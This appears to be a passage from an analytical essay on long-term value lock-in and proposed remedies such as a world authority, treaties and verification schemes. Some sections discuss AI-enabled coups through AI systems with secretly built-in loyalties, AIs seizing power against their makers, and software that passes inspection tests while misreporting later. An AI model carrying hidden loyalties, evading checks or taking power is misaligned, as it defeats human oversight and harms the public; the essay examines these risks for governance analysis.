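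Rival powers could lock in an agreement together. For example, two countries might each align their military and police AIs with a treaty and check that the other had done the same. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that such agreements could persist even if both sides came to regret them.

Space settlement might make the distribution of power permanent without any agreement. If star systems are easy to defend, the groups that are strongest or richest when settlement begins could own most of the accessible universe from then on. This could happen soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. MacAskill thinks a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies too. Easy defence might prevent value erosion, but it would also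 protect a foolish or unfair division of the stars.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, a variance of 0.25. If there were a one-in-three chance that this century would settle which, and otherwise nothing changed, the expected variance would fall by a third. It would fall by about the same amount if events were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to 79–21 in one direction or the other. His estimate is therefore compatible with a high chance of partial lock-in or a lower chance of total lock-in.

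The estimate is a personal judgement, and MacAskill isn't confident that the events behind it will happen. In a summary of Forethought's paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. A reader replied by asking whether several undying institutions with different values would keep fighting, so that natural selection would continue among them. Selection might continue if they could conquer each other, and values could then erode after all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that something close to the strategy-stealing assumption may hold for AIs, which would largely prevent this, but Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the assumption apply here too.

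### Turning short-term power into long-term power

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can secure their position for only ten years. If they use that time to make themselves safe for another 20 years, and those 20 to prepare for the next 40, they may never lose power. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, in which a group gradually becomes more stable while learning how to build loyal AIs. The group could begin without knowing which values it wanted to lock in. Its motives might be defensive, because AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need unusual stability just to live out their natural lives.

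Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Take a regime with a constant 10 per cent risk of losing power each decade (all the figures here are illustrative). It has a 35 per cent chance of surviving for a century, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and almost no chance of surviving for a millennium. Now suppose that the risk is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the 40 after that, and so on. The chance of surviving indefinitely is:

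0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

| Years in power | Survival with a constant risk | Survival with a halving risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 70 | 48% | 83% |
| 150 | 21% | 82% |
| 1,270 | about 1 in 650,000 | 81% |

If the risk keeps halving, the regime faces more than half of its total danger in its first decade and nearly nine-tenths in its first 70 years, so people who want to undo a mistake would have to notice it early.

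The 81 per cent is sensitive to the assumptions. A regime that started with a 50 per cent risk and halved it each period would have only a 29 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the periods doubled in length but the risk in each stayed at 10 per cent, the regime would have about a 17 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 million years and would eventually fall. Even a small risk would eventually end the regime if it never declined. If the only risk were a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction each century, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years.

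History gives limited support to the idea that governments become more secure with age. *Cliophysics*, a statistical study of how long African political systems last, found that in some countries the risk of a change is high at first, then constant, and then rises again as the state loses legitimacy. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* simulated the growth and collapse of agrarian states. In the simulation, large states had fewer rivals able to invade them but didn't last correspondingly longer. The largest empires all collapsed from within, after their elites ran out of opportunities.

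Both findings are evidence against assuming that ten years in power will make the next twenty safer. They are weaker evidence about a regime run by loyal AIs, which wouldn't depend on an ambitious human elite. But its leaders would first have to get through the early years, when they still needed human officials and soldiers, and the escape-velocity calculation puts most of the risk in those years.

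### Whether anyone could become dominant

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that no institution has ever been dominant in the sense Finnveden and colleagues assume. They think the most important question about lock-in is whether and how a dominant institution could emerge, and that the answer depends more on politics than on technology. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights help stop anyone from becoming that powerful. If AGI emerges in liberal democracies, Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from there to a dominant institution. They also don't see why rival groups would agree to create one, when those groups can already make deals through contracts and legislation without binding themselves for ever.

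They also doubt that AIs would be so obedient. AIs with their own goals might come into conflict with leaders and demand a share of the wealth, as poor citizens have done. In effect, this is a doubt that alignment would succeed. AIs independent enough to bargain with a ruler might keep power divided, but they might also take it for themselves.

The escape-velocity argument answers part of the objection. If a government can become dominant in stages, the fact that nobody is dominant yet proves little, and Finnveden and colleagues add that a world government hasn't been technologically feasible for very long. But MacAskill's example begins with a world government already in place, which is much of what Goldstein and Salib doubt. He argues separately that one power could get ahead because AI might improve so quickly during an intelligence explosion that even a small lead would soon become decisive.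 A country could also lock in its values at home and become a global hegemon later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise suggests that explosive growth could make a global government more likely. The dispute is then about whether a leading country could pull that far ahead before its rivals caught up or its own voters and courts restrained it, which the arguments about error correction and loyal AIs don't settle.

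Liberal institutions would also have to keep working for a very long time. If they held the chance of a permanent takeover to 1 in 1,000 each year (an illustrative figure), the chance of one within a thousand years would still be 63 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a society with any fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state should be expected to end up in one. But the yearly chance could fall, because a society that divides power could use each safe decade to make the next one safer, just as a dictator could. It might then have a good chance of avoiding a takeover indefinitely.

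Goldstein and Salib's objection is least reassuring about remedies that aim to create a dominant institution. People who propose a world authority to stop value erosion can't take comfort from the fact that none has ever existed, because they plan to build one. The objection is more reassuring about remedies that keep power divided, provided that none of those sharing power could later grow too strong for the others to restrain.

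Goldstein and Salib also question how much lock-in would matter. They argue that markets can satisfy people's preferences even if their moral views never improve, so a future with fixed values could still go well. They concede that this is less reassuring to those who think welfare consists of particular goods, such as pleasure, art and friendship. Judging a remedy therefore requires estimating how bad a locked-in future would be, as well as how likely it is to last.

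### A break-even rule

Let a good future be worth 1, the future without a remedy E, and a future locked into flawed values L. An attempted remedy succeeds with probability g, locks in flawed values with probability l, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is g + lL + (1 − g − l)E. Subtracting E, the value of not trying, leaves g(1 − E) − l(E − L). The attempt is therefore worth making when:

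g(1 − E) > l(E − L)

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by the gain from success, and the right side is the chance of lock-in multiplied by the loss from lock-in. The table gives the condition for a few illustrative values.

| | L = 0 | L = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **E = 0.2** | g > 0.25l | g > 1.5l |
| **E = 0.5** | g > l | g > 3l |
| **E = 0.8** | g > 4l | g > 9l |

When L is 0, a flawed lock-in is worth nothing. Someone who thinks competition would destroy most of what matters, and so puts E at 0.2, should accept a remedy even if it is up to four times as likely to cause lock-in as to succeed, but someone who puts E at 0.8 should reject it unless success is more than four times as likely as lock-in. These two people could agree on everything a proposed world authority would do and still disagree about whether to accept it.

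A negative L means the locked-in future is worse than no future at all. MacAskill thinks this is a real possibility under a global dictator, because people who seize power are more likely to be sadists or psychopaths. If L is −1, so that the flawed future is as bad as the good one is good, even the person with an E of 0.2 needs success to be more than one and a half times as likely as lock-in. With an E of 0.8, it must be more than nine times as likely. But a flawed but tolerable regime could be better than what competition would leave. L is then greater than E, and any attempt with a chance of either outcome passes the test.

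Goldstein and Salib reason in the same way, with a different value for success, about a well-meaning group that could seize power. The group has a 20 per cent chance of producing a future half as good as the best possible one, while liberal institutions would reliably produce one 45 per cent as good. If a failed seizure leaves nothing of value, the expected value of seizing power is only 10 per cent of the best possible future, so it would be the worse choice even if liberal institutions reached only 15 per cent.

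The rule treats a success and a flawed lock-in as equally permanent. Suppose instead that either kind of regime has a probability s of lasting, and otherwise collapses early and returns the world to where it was. This multiplies both sides of the inequality by s, so the break-even point stays the same. The claim that bad regimes always fall in the end therefore supports a risky remedy only if there is some reason to expect good ones to last longer. If a good regime had an 81 per cent chance of lasting, and expiry dates or amendment rules cut a flawed one's chance to 40 per cent, the tolerable ratio of lock-in to success would roughly double, from four to about eight when E is 0.2 and L is 0.

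It is optimistic to assume that an unsuccessful attempt otherwise changes nothing, since a failed bid for world power could start a war. Any such damage, multiplied by its probability, belongs on the right side of the inequality. E also has to cover everything that might happen if nobody makes the attempt now. The chance that someone else locks in bad values first lowers E, and the chance that people find a better remedy later raises it.

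## Judging a single world authority

The break-even rule favours a drastic remedy when competition would otherwise destroy most of what matters. The most drastic remedy proposed is a single world authority. Bostrom thinks nothing less would work if competition tends to wipe out worthwhile lives.

Bostrom sees only two ways for a society to protect worthwhile lives from more efficient competitors. It can stop the competitors from arising, or it can change what it rewards so that they don't win. He rejects prevention as a general solution. Computers can correct copying errors, but new kinds of agent also appear when people swap mental modules, enhance themselves, grow up or come across new ideas. To prevent all this, a society would have to forbid its members to experiment on themselves or reorganise anything. Even then it would be too late, because some people alive now already have the preferences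 that prevention is meant to rule out, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He would keep prevention for clear and specific dangers, such as powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

The remaining option is to change rewards, which an authority could do by adjusting the laws and institutions that already help decide who prospers. It could ban outsourcing, but a ban would be expensive, because outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole. People would then outsource only where it pays best, and the authority could set the tax as high as needed for whole minds to thrive. He would leave most mindless agents alone, since many would be useful, as other species are to people now. The dangerous ones would shrink the space left for worthwhile lives, so the authority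 could limit what they own.

A tax on the rivals from the earlier example shows how this would work, and why one country couldn't do it alone. The figures are again illustrative. People who care about leisure and art hold 99 per cent of a country's wealth, which grows at 2 per cent a year, while the rivals' wealth grows at 3. Each year the government takes a fraction t of the rivals' wealth and gives it to the others. If the rivals hold a share r of all wealth, the two groups grow equally fast when:

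3% − t = 2% + t × r / (1 − r), so t = 1% × (1 − r)

With r at 0.01, a tax of 0.99 per cent keeps the shares at 99 to 1 for as long as it lasts. The country then grows at 2.01 per cent, while an untaxed neighbour that starts at the same size and contains only rivals grows at 3 per cent. After 70 years the taxed country is half the size of its neighbour, and after 300 years about a twentieth. If it abolished the tax, it could eventually grow nearly as fast, but only because the rivals inside it would have taken over. A world authority could levy the same tax and lose only growth, since nobody outside it would be growing faster.

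Bostrom doubts that people who value leisure could preserve it just by paying for it themselves. One reason is that everyone would leave the common fund to others. He also doubts that property rights would hold, because powerful rivals could seize what they wanted in a coup or get it more quietly by influencing legislation. And some people who value leisure would stop valuing it, or have offspring who didn't. Unless as many people converted in the other direction, the group would shrink even if its property were secure.

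### What could serve as the authority

A moral code could restrain competition without creating an office for a tyrant to seize. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can tell who doesn't, joining benefits even those who don't believe in it, and the code spreads to everyone. But it would have to be detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. A ban on plague weapons is simple to state and police, but a code that set the right tax on outsourcing would be far harder to agree on. A self-enforcing code would also be hard to repeal, because everyone might privately come to doubt it but keep punishing defectors for fear of being punished if they stopped.

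A superintelligent machine could govern so lightly that people hardly noticed it. It might guarantee security, enforce a few background conditions and leave everything else alone. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be rigid, unimaginative or prone to expand its own powers just because large human bureaucracies are. It could permit experiments and intervene only if one threatened its constitution. But people would depend entirely on the machine's goals, which somebody would have to choose.

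Bostrom also counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton, and even a world whose cultures all share the same basic values. In every case, the arrangement has to be able to overrule anyone. Even if an authority usually uses this power with restraint, there is no guarantee that it always will.

### Whether selection would stop

Preventing challenges from inside looks harder for a singleton than keeping out rivals. One reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias predicts that factions would form as soon as there was a single government, because people define themselves by their enemies as well as by their team.

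Those factions could fight over the tax on rivals. The rivals would have strong reason to lobby against it, and Bostrom's worry about bought legislation applies to a world legislature at least as much as to a free market. According to the formula, if the authority waits until the rivals hold half of all wealth, a tax of 0.5 per cent would still be enough to stop them from gaining more. But reducing their share would take a higher rate, and by then they could spend half the world's wealth on opposing it.

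Officials also compete with each other, and those who want bigger budgets and more powers may rise faster than those who don't. An authority set up to protect leisure and friendship could therefore end up run by people who care little about either. Ideas would also go on competing for believers, and a tax on outsourcing does nothing about an ideology that spreads because it is catchy. So selection would continue inside a singleton. The authority would still be better placed than a single country, because it could change the rules of these contests without losing ground to anyone outside. Assadi makes the modest claim that under one government, the pressures shaping the world could at least be chosen.

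Distance is a further problem, since settlers several light years away could ignore the law long before anyone came to enforce it. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and requiring that all their descendants share it. Checks would become stricter as technology improved, reducing the chance of defection towards zero. The singleton could delay settling space until it could do this. The scheme might well prevent erosion of values among colonists, but it would create people who can't reject the basic law, so they would carry any mistake in it to new settlements.

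The authority also has to outlast the danger. Suppose it held the shares at 99 to 1 for a thousand years and then broke up. With the same gap in growth rates as before, the two groups would become equal about 460 years later, which is how long it would have taken without the authority. The authority would have delayed this by a thousand years, which would be valuable in itself. It would prevent it only if something had changed permanently in the meantime, for instance if growth had ended or defence had become easy. The successor states might also inherit the authority's weapons and surveillance system.

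### Routes, and who they would put in charge

Life on Earth has tended to organise on ever larger scales, from single cells to ant colonies and from foraging bands to superpowers. Assadi thinks it may be reasonable to extend the trend to a world government, and Bostrom considers an eventual singleton more likely than not. But Assadi also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, so there have always been many competitors.

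National elites might gradually hand power to global institutions. Assadi notes that very different countries have similar laws on human cloning, and cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites could merge into a global one that comes to act as a government. The people in charge would then be much the same people who run ministries and international bodies now. This route is peaceful, and slow enough to give everyone else time to object. Yet a world government meant to end unchosen change might itself arise without anyone deciding to create it. A few countries would probably also refuse to join, so Assadi expects some coercion alongside consent.

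A new religion or ideology could move faster. Someone in the year 600 wondering which state might come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. Believers who united the world would presumably put their own teachers in charge, and they would have the least interest in keeping the question of values open.

Conquest would give power to whoever pulled ahead. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15, which means its output grew about 17 times relative to the rest of the world's. The same multiple would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76, or three times as much as everyone else together. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take it to, say, 95 per cent, which looks too high. Whether such a lead would be enough for conquest depends on weapons.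 North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's income, but its nuclear arsenal gives it far more than a twentieth of the influence. If one power had a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, conquest could become possible without any change in wealth. If several countries accelerated together, perhaps none would gain an overwhelming lead. Assadi adds that the eventual conqueror could be an AI acting against its makers' wishes.

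A catastrophe might also persuade people to unite, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. The winners of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council, which suggests that the winners of a third would write the world authority's constitution.

Some scholars of international relations expect unification without any such shock. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, find proponents of unification in three schools of thought. Realists hold that states seek security above all because no higher power protects them. Some realists concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons, which let even a small state destroy a large one, gave every state a reason to submit to a common power. James Burnham expected either the ruin of civilisation or an empire with a monopoly on nuclear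 weapons. Constructivists think that ideas such as honour also drive states. The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations want recognition as equals badly enough to risk their safety for it, and that only a world state could secure it for everyone. He guesses that one will exist within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and the spread of democracy to bind countries together until war between them is practically impossible, as it now is within the European Union.

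Jebari and Adler call all of these outcomes a "world system of governance", meaning institutions that prevent wars, settle disputes and make cooperation easier. This category suits their argument that the risk of human extinction will fall, but it is too broad for Bostrom, who needs an authority able to change what competition rewards. A world organised like the European Union might have no wars and still leave firms and digital minds free to compete until they had eliminated everything that didn't help them compete. Wendt's world state comes closer, and Burnham's empire closer still, but whoever held the bombs would rule that empire. Agreement that the world will unite somehow is therefore weak evidence that it will get the authority Bostrom needs.

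The realist John Mearsheimer rejects the whole forecast. He argues that oceans prevent any state from conquering the world, and that international institutions merely serve the powerful states behind them. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyberwarfare have made oceans less of a barrier, but they leave his liberal critics to answer the point about institutions. That point matters more for judging a remedy, because if Mearsheimer is right about it, even a gradual and peaceful union would end up serving its strongest members.

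Consent is the least alarming way to build a world authority, but each government has a reason to withhold the powers the authority would need. Conquest could secure those powers, but it would give them to people who had just shown they were willing to use them on everyone else.

### Totalitarian capture

Caplan fears world government because it would free tyrants from a dilemma. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on its choice of successors. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith in the system. In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that a global regime could "economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind". It might even prefer stagnation, because a ruler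 who wants to stay in power will find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous.

Bostrom wants an authority without competitors because nobody could then punish it for spending resources on art and friendship instead of output. But the same lack of competitors would also leave it free to spend those resources on secret police.

Defenders of global institutions reply that people exaggerate the danger of governments because what governments do is visible. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, published by the IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, a speaker compares Soviet Russia with Somalia and claims that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than having no government does. True or not, the claim compares having a government with having none, but the alternative to a world government is nearly 200 national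 ones. Someone who would rather live under Stalin than in anarchy may still want other countries to exist so that they could escape to one.

A better reply is that future leaders of a tolerant singleton could compare their own system with the variety of societies inside it, for as long as the singleton stayed tolerant. Daniel Deudney, a realist whom Jebari and Adler discuss, would go further and require the consent of several separate authorities to use the most destructive weapons. This makes the system harder to capture, but it also makes it harder for the system to act. The more of its powers require such consent, the more the system resembles an agreement among independent authorities.

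Advanced AI makes capture easier by removing the need for accomplices. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group or even one person could take over a state if AIs replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always required. A head of government could have military AIs built to obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later adopts. A small group could also keep the most capable AIs to itself and use them to plan the coup and break into other people's computers.

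A coup in one country would leave the rest of the world outside the plotters' control, at least at first. A coup against a world authority would give them control everywhere at once, along with the authority's enforcement system. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems. A world authority could adopt all of these safeguards, but there would be no foreign inspectors to check that they still worked.

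Declining to build a world authority doesn't remove the danger, though. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI could be the first step toward conquering the others. Bostrom argues that a singleton created before anyone gains a decisive lead could share the benefits more fairly than one created by the leader. So the choice may be between an authority that many countries design and one that a single winner imposes. That is probably the best argument for starting early, but there may not be enough time. Wendt's forecast allows two centuries for a world state to emerge, while a decisive lead in AI might take a few years.

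### Competent governments with bad goals

Hanson used to worry mainly that a world government would decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. He thought these dangers were distant, because existing forms of government become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and a world government built on them probably wouldn't last. His Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a danger he had missed, which is that futarchy, his own invention, could make a world government competent if it works as well as he hopes. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. Someone might then give a world government the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. The government could achieve both, preventing any rival from emerging while humanity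 dwindled comfortably to extinction.

The post weakens the hope that a bad world government would be too clumsy to survive. The competence that would let an authority run Bostrom's taxes well would serve a wrong goal equally well. Hanson also thinks a competent government committed to some long-term goal that rules out a collapse of civilisation might be just what is needed, though his example is a large region, not the whole world.

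In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suspects that governments left so much to competition in the past partly because they were bad at managing things, and that this competition kept cultures healthy. Better government would let some places pursue harmful goals faster and others recover faster. He expects this variation to be beneficial in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But it helps only if successful places can outlast or teach the failures. A single world government, unlike a regional one, makes one choice of goals with no other places to learn from if it turns out badly.

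Hanson's argument about collective suicide concerns moods rather than goals. Someone whose mood changes every month, and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal, needs about a thousand safe months in a row to live 83 years. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies this to a world government that is supposed to last for trillions of years, which would need a far longer run of sane periods. A reader calculated the odds for a milder case, in which the government destroys itself only if it stays suicidal for a whole year, and this happens as often as individuals kill themselves, about 13 times in 100,000 years. The government would have a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years.

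Other readers objected that no suicidal cult has ever taken over a country, and that legislatures build in delays, so a passing mood rarely becomes law. Moods also drift gradually rather than flipping at random between extremes. These objections lower the yearly risk, but that isn't enough for a government that has to last a million years unless the risk also keeps falling.

Several readers thought Hanson had the comparison backwards, since war between states is the most likely cause of mass death and a world government would disarm them. Who is right depends on whether a government that goes mad can destroy only itself or everyone. If nine states can each destroy only themselves, humanity dies out only when all nine go mad. If each can destroy everyone, humanity faces nine dangers instead of one, and a single government would be safer. One reader took Hanson to doubt that more than one government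 now has the power to destroy everyone, which would explain the disagreement. But as another reader noted, a world government would still need armed forces to enforce disarmament, so at least one of the dangers would remain.

### What an attempt would produce

Carlsmith warns that people who try to bring competition under central control seldom get the version they had in mind. An advocate may picture a world republic with good courts and light taxes, but the negotiations, rivalries and emergencies along the way would shape the result. Every other remedy also disappoints its designers, and so does doing nothing, so the break-even rule should use the results of attempts rather than the quality of blueprints. As an invented example, suppose one attempt in five produces the intended republic and two in five lock in something with no value. Someone who thinks the world without a remedy would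 be worth 0.2 should still make the attempt, but someone who thinks it would be worth 0.5 should not, however much they admire the republic.

Assadi questions whether the problem is tractable, since a world ruled by competition may leave little room for anyone to choose otherwise. This doubt applies strongly to a world authority, because the leaders who would have to found it got where they are by competing and would be giving up what they had won. Assadi also notes that world government hasn't been feasible for long, so past failures to unite are poor evidence that it can't be done. This suggests that a world authority is possible, but not that one more campaigner or treaty would make it much more likely.

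### How it does on the five questions

A singleton with the power to tax and overrule everyone could restrain states, firms, digital minds and space colonies, which no weaker arrangement can guarantee. It would have to keep its own factions in check for as long as competition remained dangerous. Nobody has shown how to do that, but a singleton is still the strongest candidate for stopping the erosion of values.

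A single world authority does much worse on the other questions. It could be reached peacefully, but that would probably take generations and produce a body too weak for the task. The quick routes require conquest or catastrophe. An open society under a world government could find its mistakes by comparing regions and reverse them by voting, but only while its rulers allowed both. If they stopped, there would be no outside society left to serve as an example. The lack of outsiders would also make the government the most valuable thing in the world to capture and the hardest to recover. If the attempt stalled, a union of governments would leave behind some courts and treaties that people could still use, whereas a conquest could leave a world war.

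On this evidence, a world authority is a poor goal unless competition would otherwise destroy nearly everything of value and nothing less powerful could stop it. Bostrom leaves open which policies anyone should promote now. Assadi suspects that promoting agreements among several powers would be more promising than promoting a world government.

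## Judging agreements among independent powers

Assadi's case for agreements starts from people who kept one another in check without a ruler. His main example comes from *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey wanted to prevent overfishing, so they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a first spot by lot and moved over by one every day, so everyone fished the whole area over a year. The fishers enforced these rules themselves, without any outside power.

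The rota gave everyone a turn at the good spots, so nobody had much reason to feel cheated. Each spot was also guarded by the fisher whose turn it was, because he would find any intruder there and want him gone. The fishers knew each other and expected to share the same water for years. Someone who stole a good spot for a week gained only extra fish, which he couldn't use to take over the harbour.

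States managed something similar under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging chemicals in older refrigerators and spray cans. Every country suffers when the ozone layer thins, and manufacturers found substitutes at a bearable cost. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air from far away, so when emissions of one banned CFC rose again in the 2010s, they were able to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

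A country that broke the ozone rules could make cheaper refrigerators, but one that broke a ban on military AI, or on digital workers that copy themselves, might gain enough power to ignore any penalty. Its victims couldn't count on being able to retaliate later, as a fisher could the next season. Countries also have no harmless substitute for being stronger than their rivals, as they did for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they can't detect AI training from a distance by sampling the air. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty to do so, the speaker admits that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

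### Why rivals fight over what they could divide

Assadi takes his theory of failed bargains from the political scientist James Fearon, whose article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Take two states, A and B, that dispute something worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10 (all the figures in this example are illustrative). War is then worth:

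- to A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- to B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A will accept any split that gives it at least 50. B will accept any split that leaves it at least 30, which means giving A up to 70. So every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. The range is 20 wide because that is how much the two would lose in total by fighting. A race that strips out privacy or leisure has the same structure, except that the loss is what the race wastes rather than what war destroys.

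Hidden information is the first of Fearon's two obstacles. Suppose A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85 per cent, and B thinks this is as likely as not. With the weapon, A expects 75 from a war and won't accept less. B could offer 75, which A would accept either way, and keep 25. Or it could offer just over 50, which A would accept only if it had no weapon. The low offer would leave B with nearly 50 half the time and a war worth 15 − 10 = 5 the other half, an average of about 27.5. That is more than 25, so B makes the low offer, and half the time the two sides go to war, even though both would have done better with any split that gave an armed A between 75 and 95.

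A could tell B about the weapon, but if A had no weapon, it would make the same claim to get a better deal. Proof might convince B, but it could also show B how to defeat the weapon. In Assadi's example, the United States might make its nuclear forces easier to destroy by proving that they would survive a first strike.

The second obstacle is that neither side can make a binding promise, which can ruin a deal even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose both sides know that the 60 per cent figure is right and agree to give A 60. A is now richer, and its chance of winning a later war rises to 80 per cent. War would then be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to B, so A could come back and demand up to 90. B can foresee this, and fighting now is worth 30 to it, so it does better to fight unless it expects to keep its 40 for a long time before A returns. A might sincerely want to promise that it will stop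 at 60, but no court can enforce that promise against a sovereign state.

This second obstacle is worse for a treaty against value erosion than for most treaties. In an ordinary border dispute, a state gets stronger from what the agreement gives it. Here it could also get stronger by breaking the agreement, because the forbidden activity is what gives states power. A few months of undetected cheating might move the odds from 60 to 80.

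Leaders also make mistakes. Assadi suggests that Germany, Russia and Austria might have stayed out of the First World War if their leaders had foreseen how large it would become, and that AI assistants could help future leaders foresee such outcomes. But better foresight wouldn't have saved the deal in the last example, where B fights because it foresees correctly.

### Deposits, inspections and treaty machines

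Countries can make a promise binding by putting something at stake in advance. Jon Hovi and his collaborators, whom Assadi cites, propose that countries place large sums in escrow when they sign an environmental treaty and forfeit the money if they break it. Peace treaties could do the same. If cheating is worth 20 to a country and the others would catch it half the time, the deposit must be more than 40 to deter cheating (these figures are also invented).

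Requiring members to deposit money that they lose if they cheat could work well for an agreement like the CFC ban. It works much less well when cheating might let a country dominate the others, because no country can deposit more than it owns, and a dominant country could take its deposit back. The members also need someone to hold the money whom none of them can bully. Cryptographic escrow services with no central operator already exist, but Assadi notes that people mostly use them for ransomware and other crimes.

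Inspection deals with hidden information more directly. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could check each other's AI development now, without futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This is probably the quickest route to a verified agreement, but it requires each side to expose the secrets it most wants to keep. Auditors would still need a way to find undeclared projects.

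Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, points out that verification made nuclear arms control agreements possible between countries that didn't trust each other. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that those verification systems took decades to build, and that there isn't that much time now.

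Cryptography might one day let governments check each other's compliance without seeing each other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government might use one to show that it had stayed under a limit on computing power without revealing what it had computed. But the proof would cover only the records used to produce it. It would miss a second data centre that kept no records, so inspectors would still have to search for such sites in person.

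The most ambitious idea is the "treaty bot", a machine that rivals build together to enforce their agreement and that neither can command. Assadi doubts that they could trust one another to build it honestly, citing the Underhanded C Contest, where entrants write programs that look harmless to expert readers but aren't. The organisers ran the 2015 contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament organisation. In their scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons under inspection. A detector measures each object and compares it with a trusted reference. To protect weapon secrets, the software reports only whether the object is a weapon.

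Contestants had to write software that behaved correctly in tests but later misidentified other objects as weapons. A country could then get credit for dismantling fakes and keep more of its real warheads. The winning program altered the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a weapon.

One contest can't show how often real inspectors would miss such a trick. The AI governance researcher Lennart Heim suggested to Assadi that the winning method might have failed in a programming language that lets engineers prove how a program will behave, though they could still misinterpret what they had proved. But the contest software had to answer only one question, and a machine that interpreted a whole treaty would give a saboteur far more places to hide something.

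Some writers expect the problem to disappear once AGI systems negotiate, because the systems could show each other their code and rewrite themselves so that they had to keep their promises. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident of this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about their own intentions from their code than we learn about ours from a brain scan.

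### A party that doesn't want the bargain

All these devices help rivals who would like an agreement but can't rely on one. A power-maximiser is different. It might accept a division of territory, since war uses up its resources too. But it would use its share to keep growing, and a treaty against value erosion has to limit that growth.

Greater wealth may not reduce competition either. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity gives people more to steal from each other but also makes them want it less, and that the second effect is probably stronger. But the second effect depends on people becoming satisfied with what they have, which a power-maximiser never does.

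A treaty therefore has to cover parties that never wanted it and leave very few resources outside its rules. If one millionth of all resources escaped the rules and grew ten percentage points a year faster than the rest (illustrative figures), they would equal the rest after ln(1,000,000) / 0.1 ≈ 138 years, by the growth formula used earlier. Reducing the escaped share a thousandfold, to one billionth, would extend this only to about 207 years.

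| Years since the escape | Share held by those who escaped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 46 | 0.01% |
| 92 | 1% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 184 | 99% |

This is less hopeless than the bottom row suggests. For the first 92 years, the treaty's members are at least 99 times as rich as the group that escaped. If they can find and reach that group, they have generations to act. They could also suspend their own limits and try to match its growth, though that would bring back the competition the treaty was meant to stop. The main danger comes from places where members can't look or can't intervene, such as a settlement several light years away.

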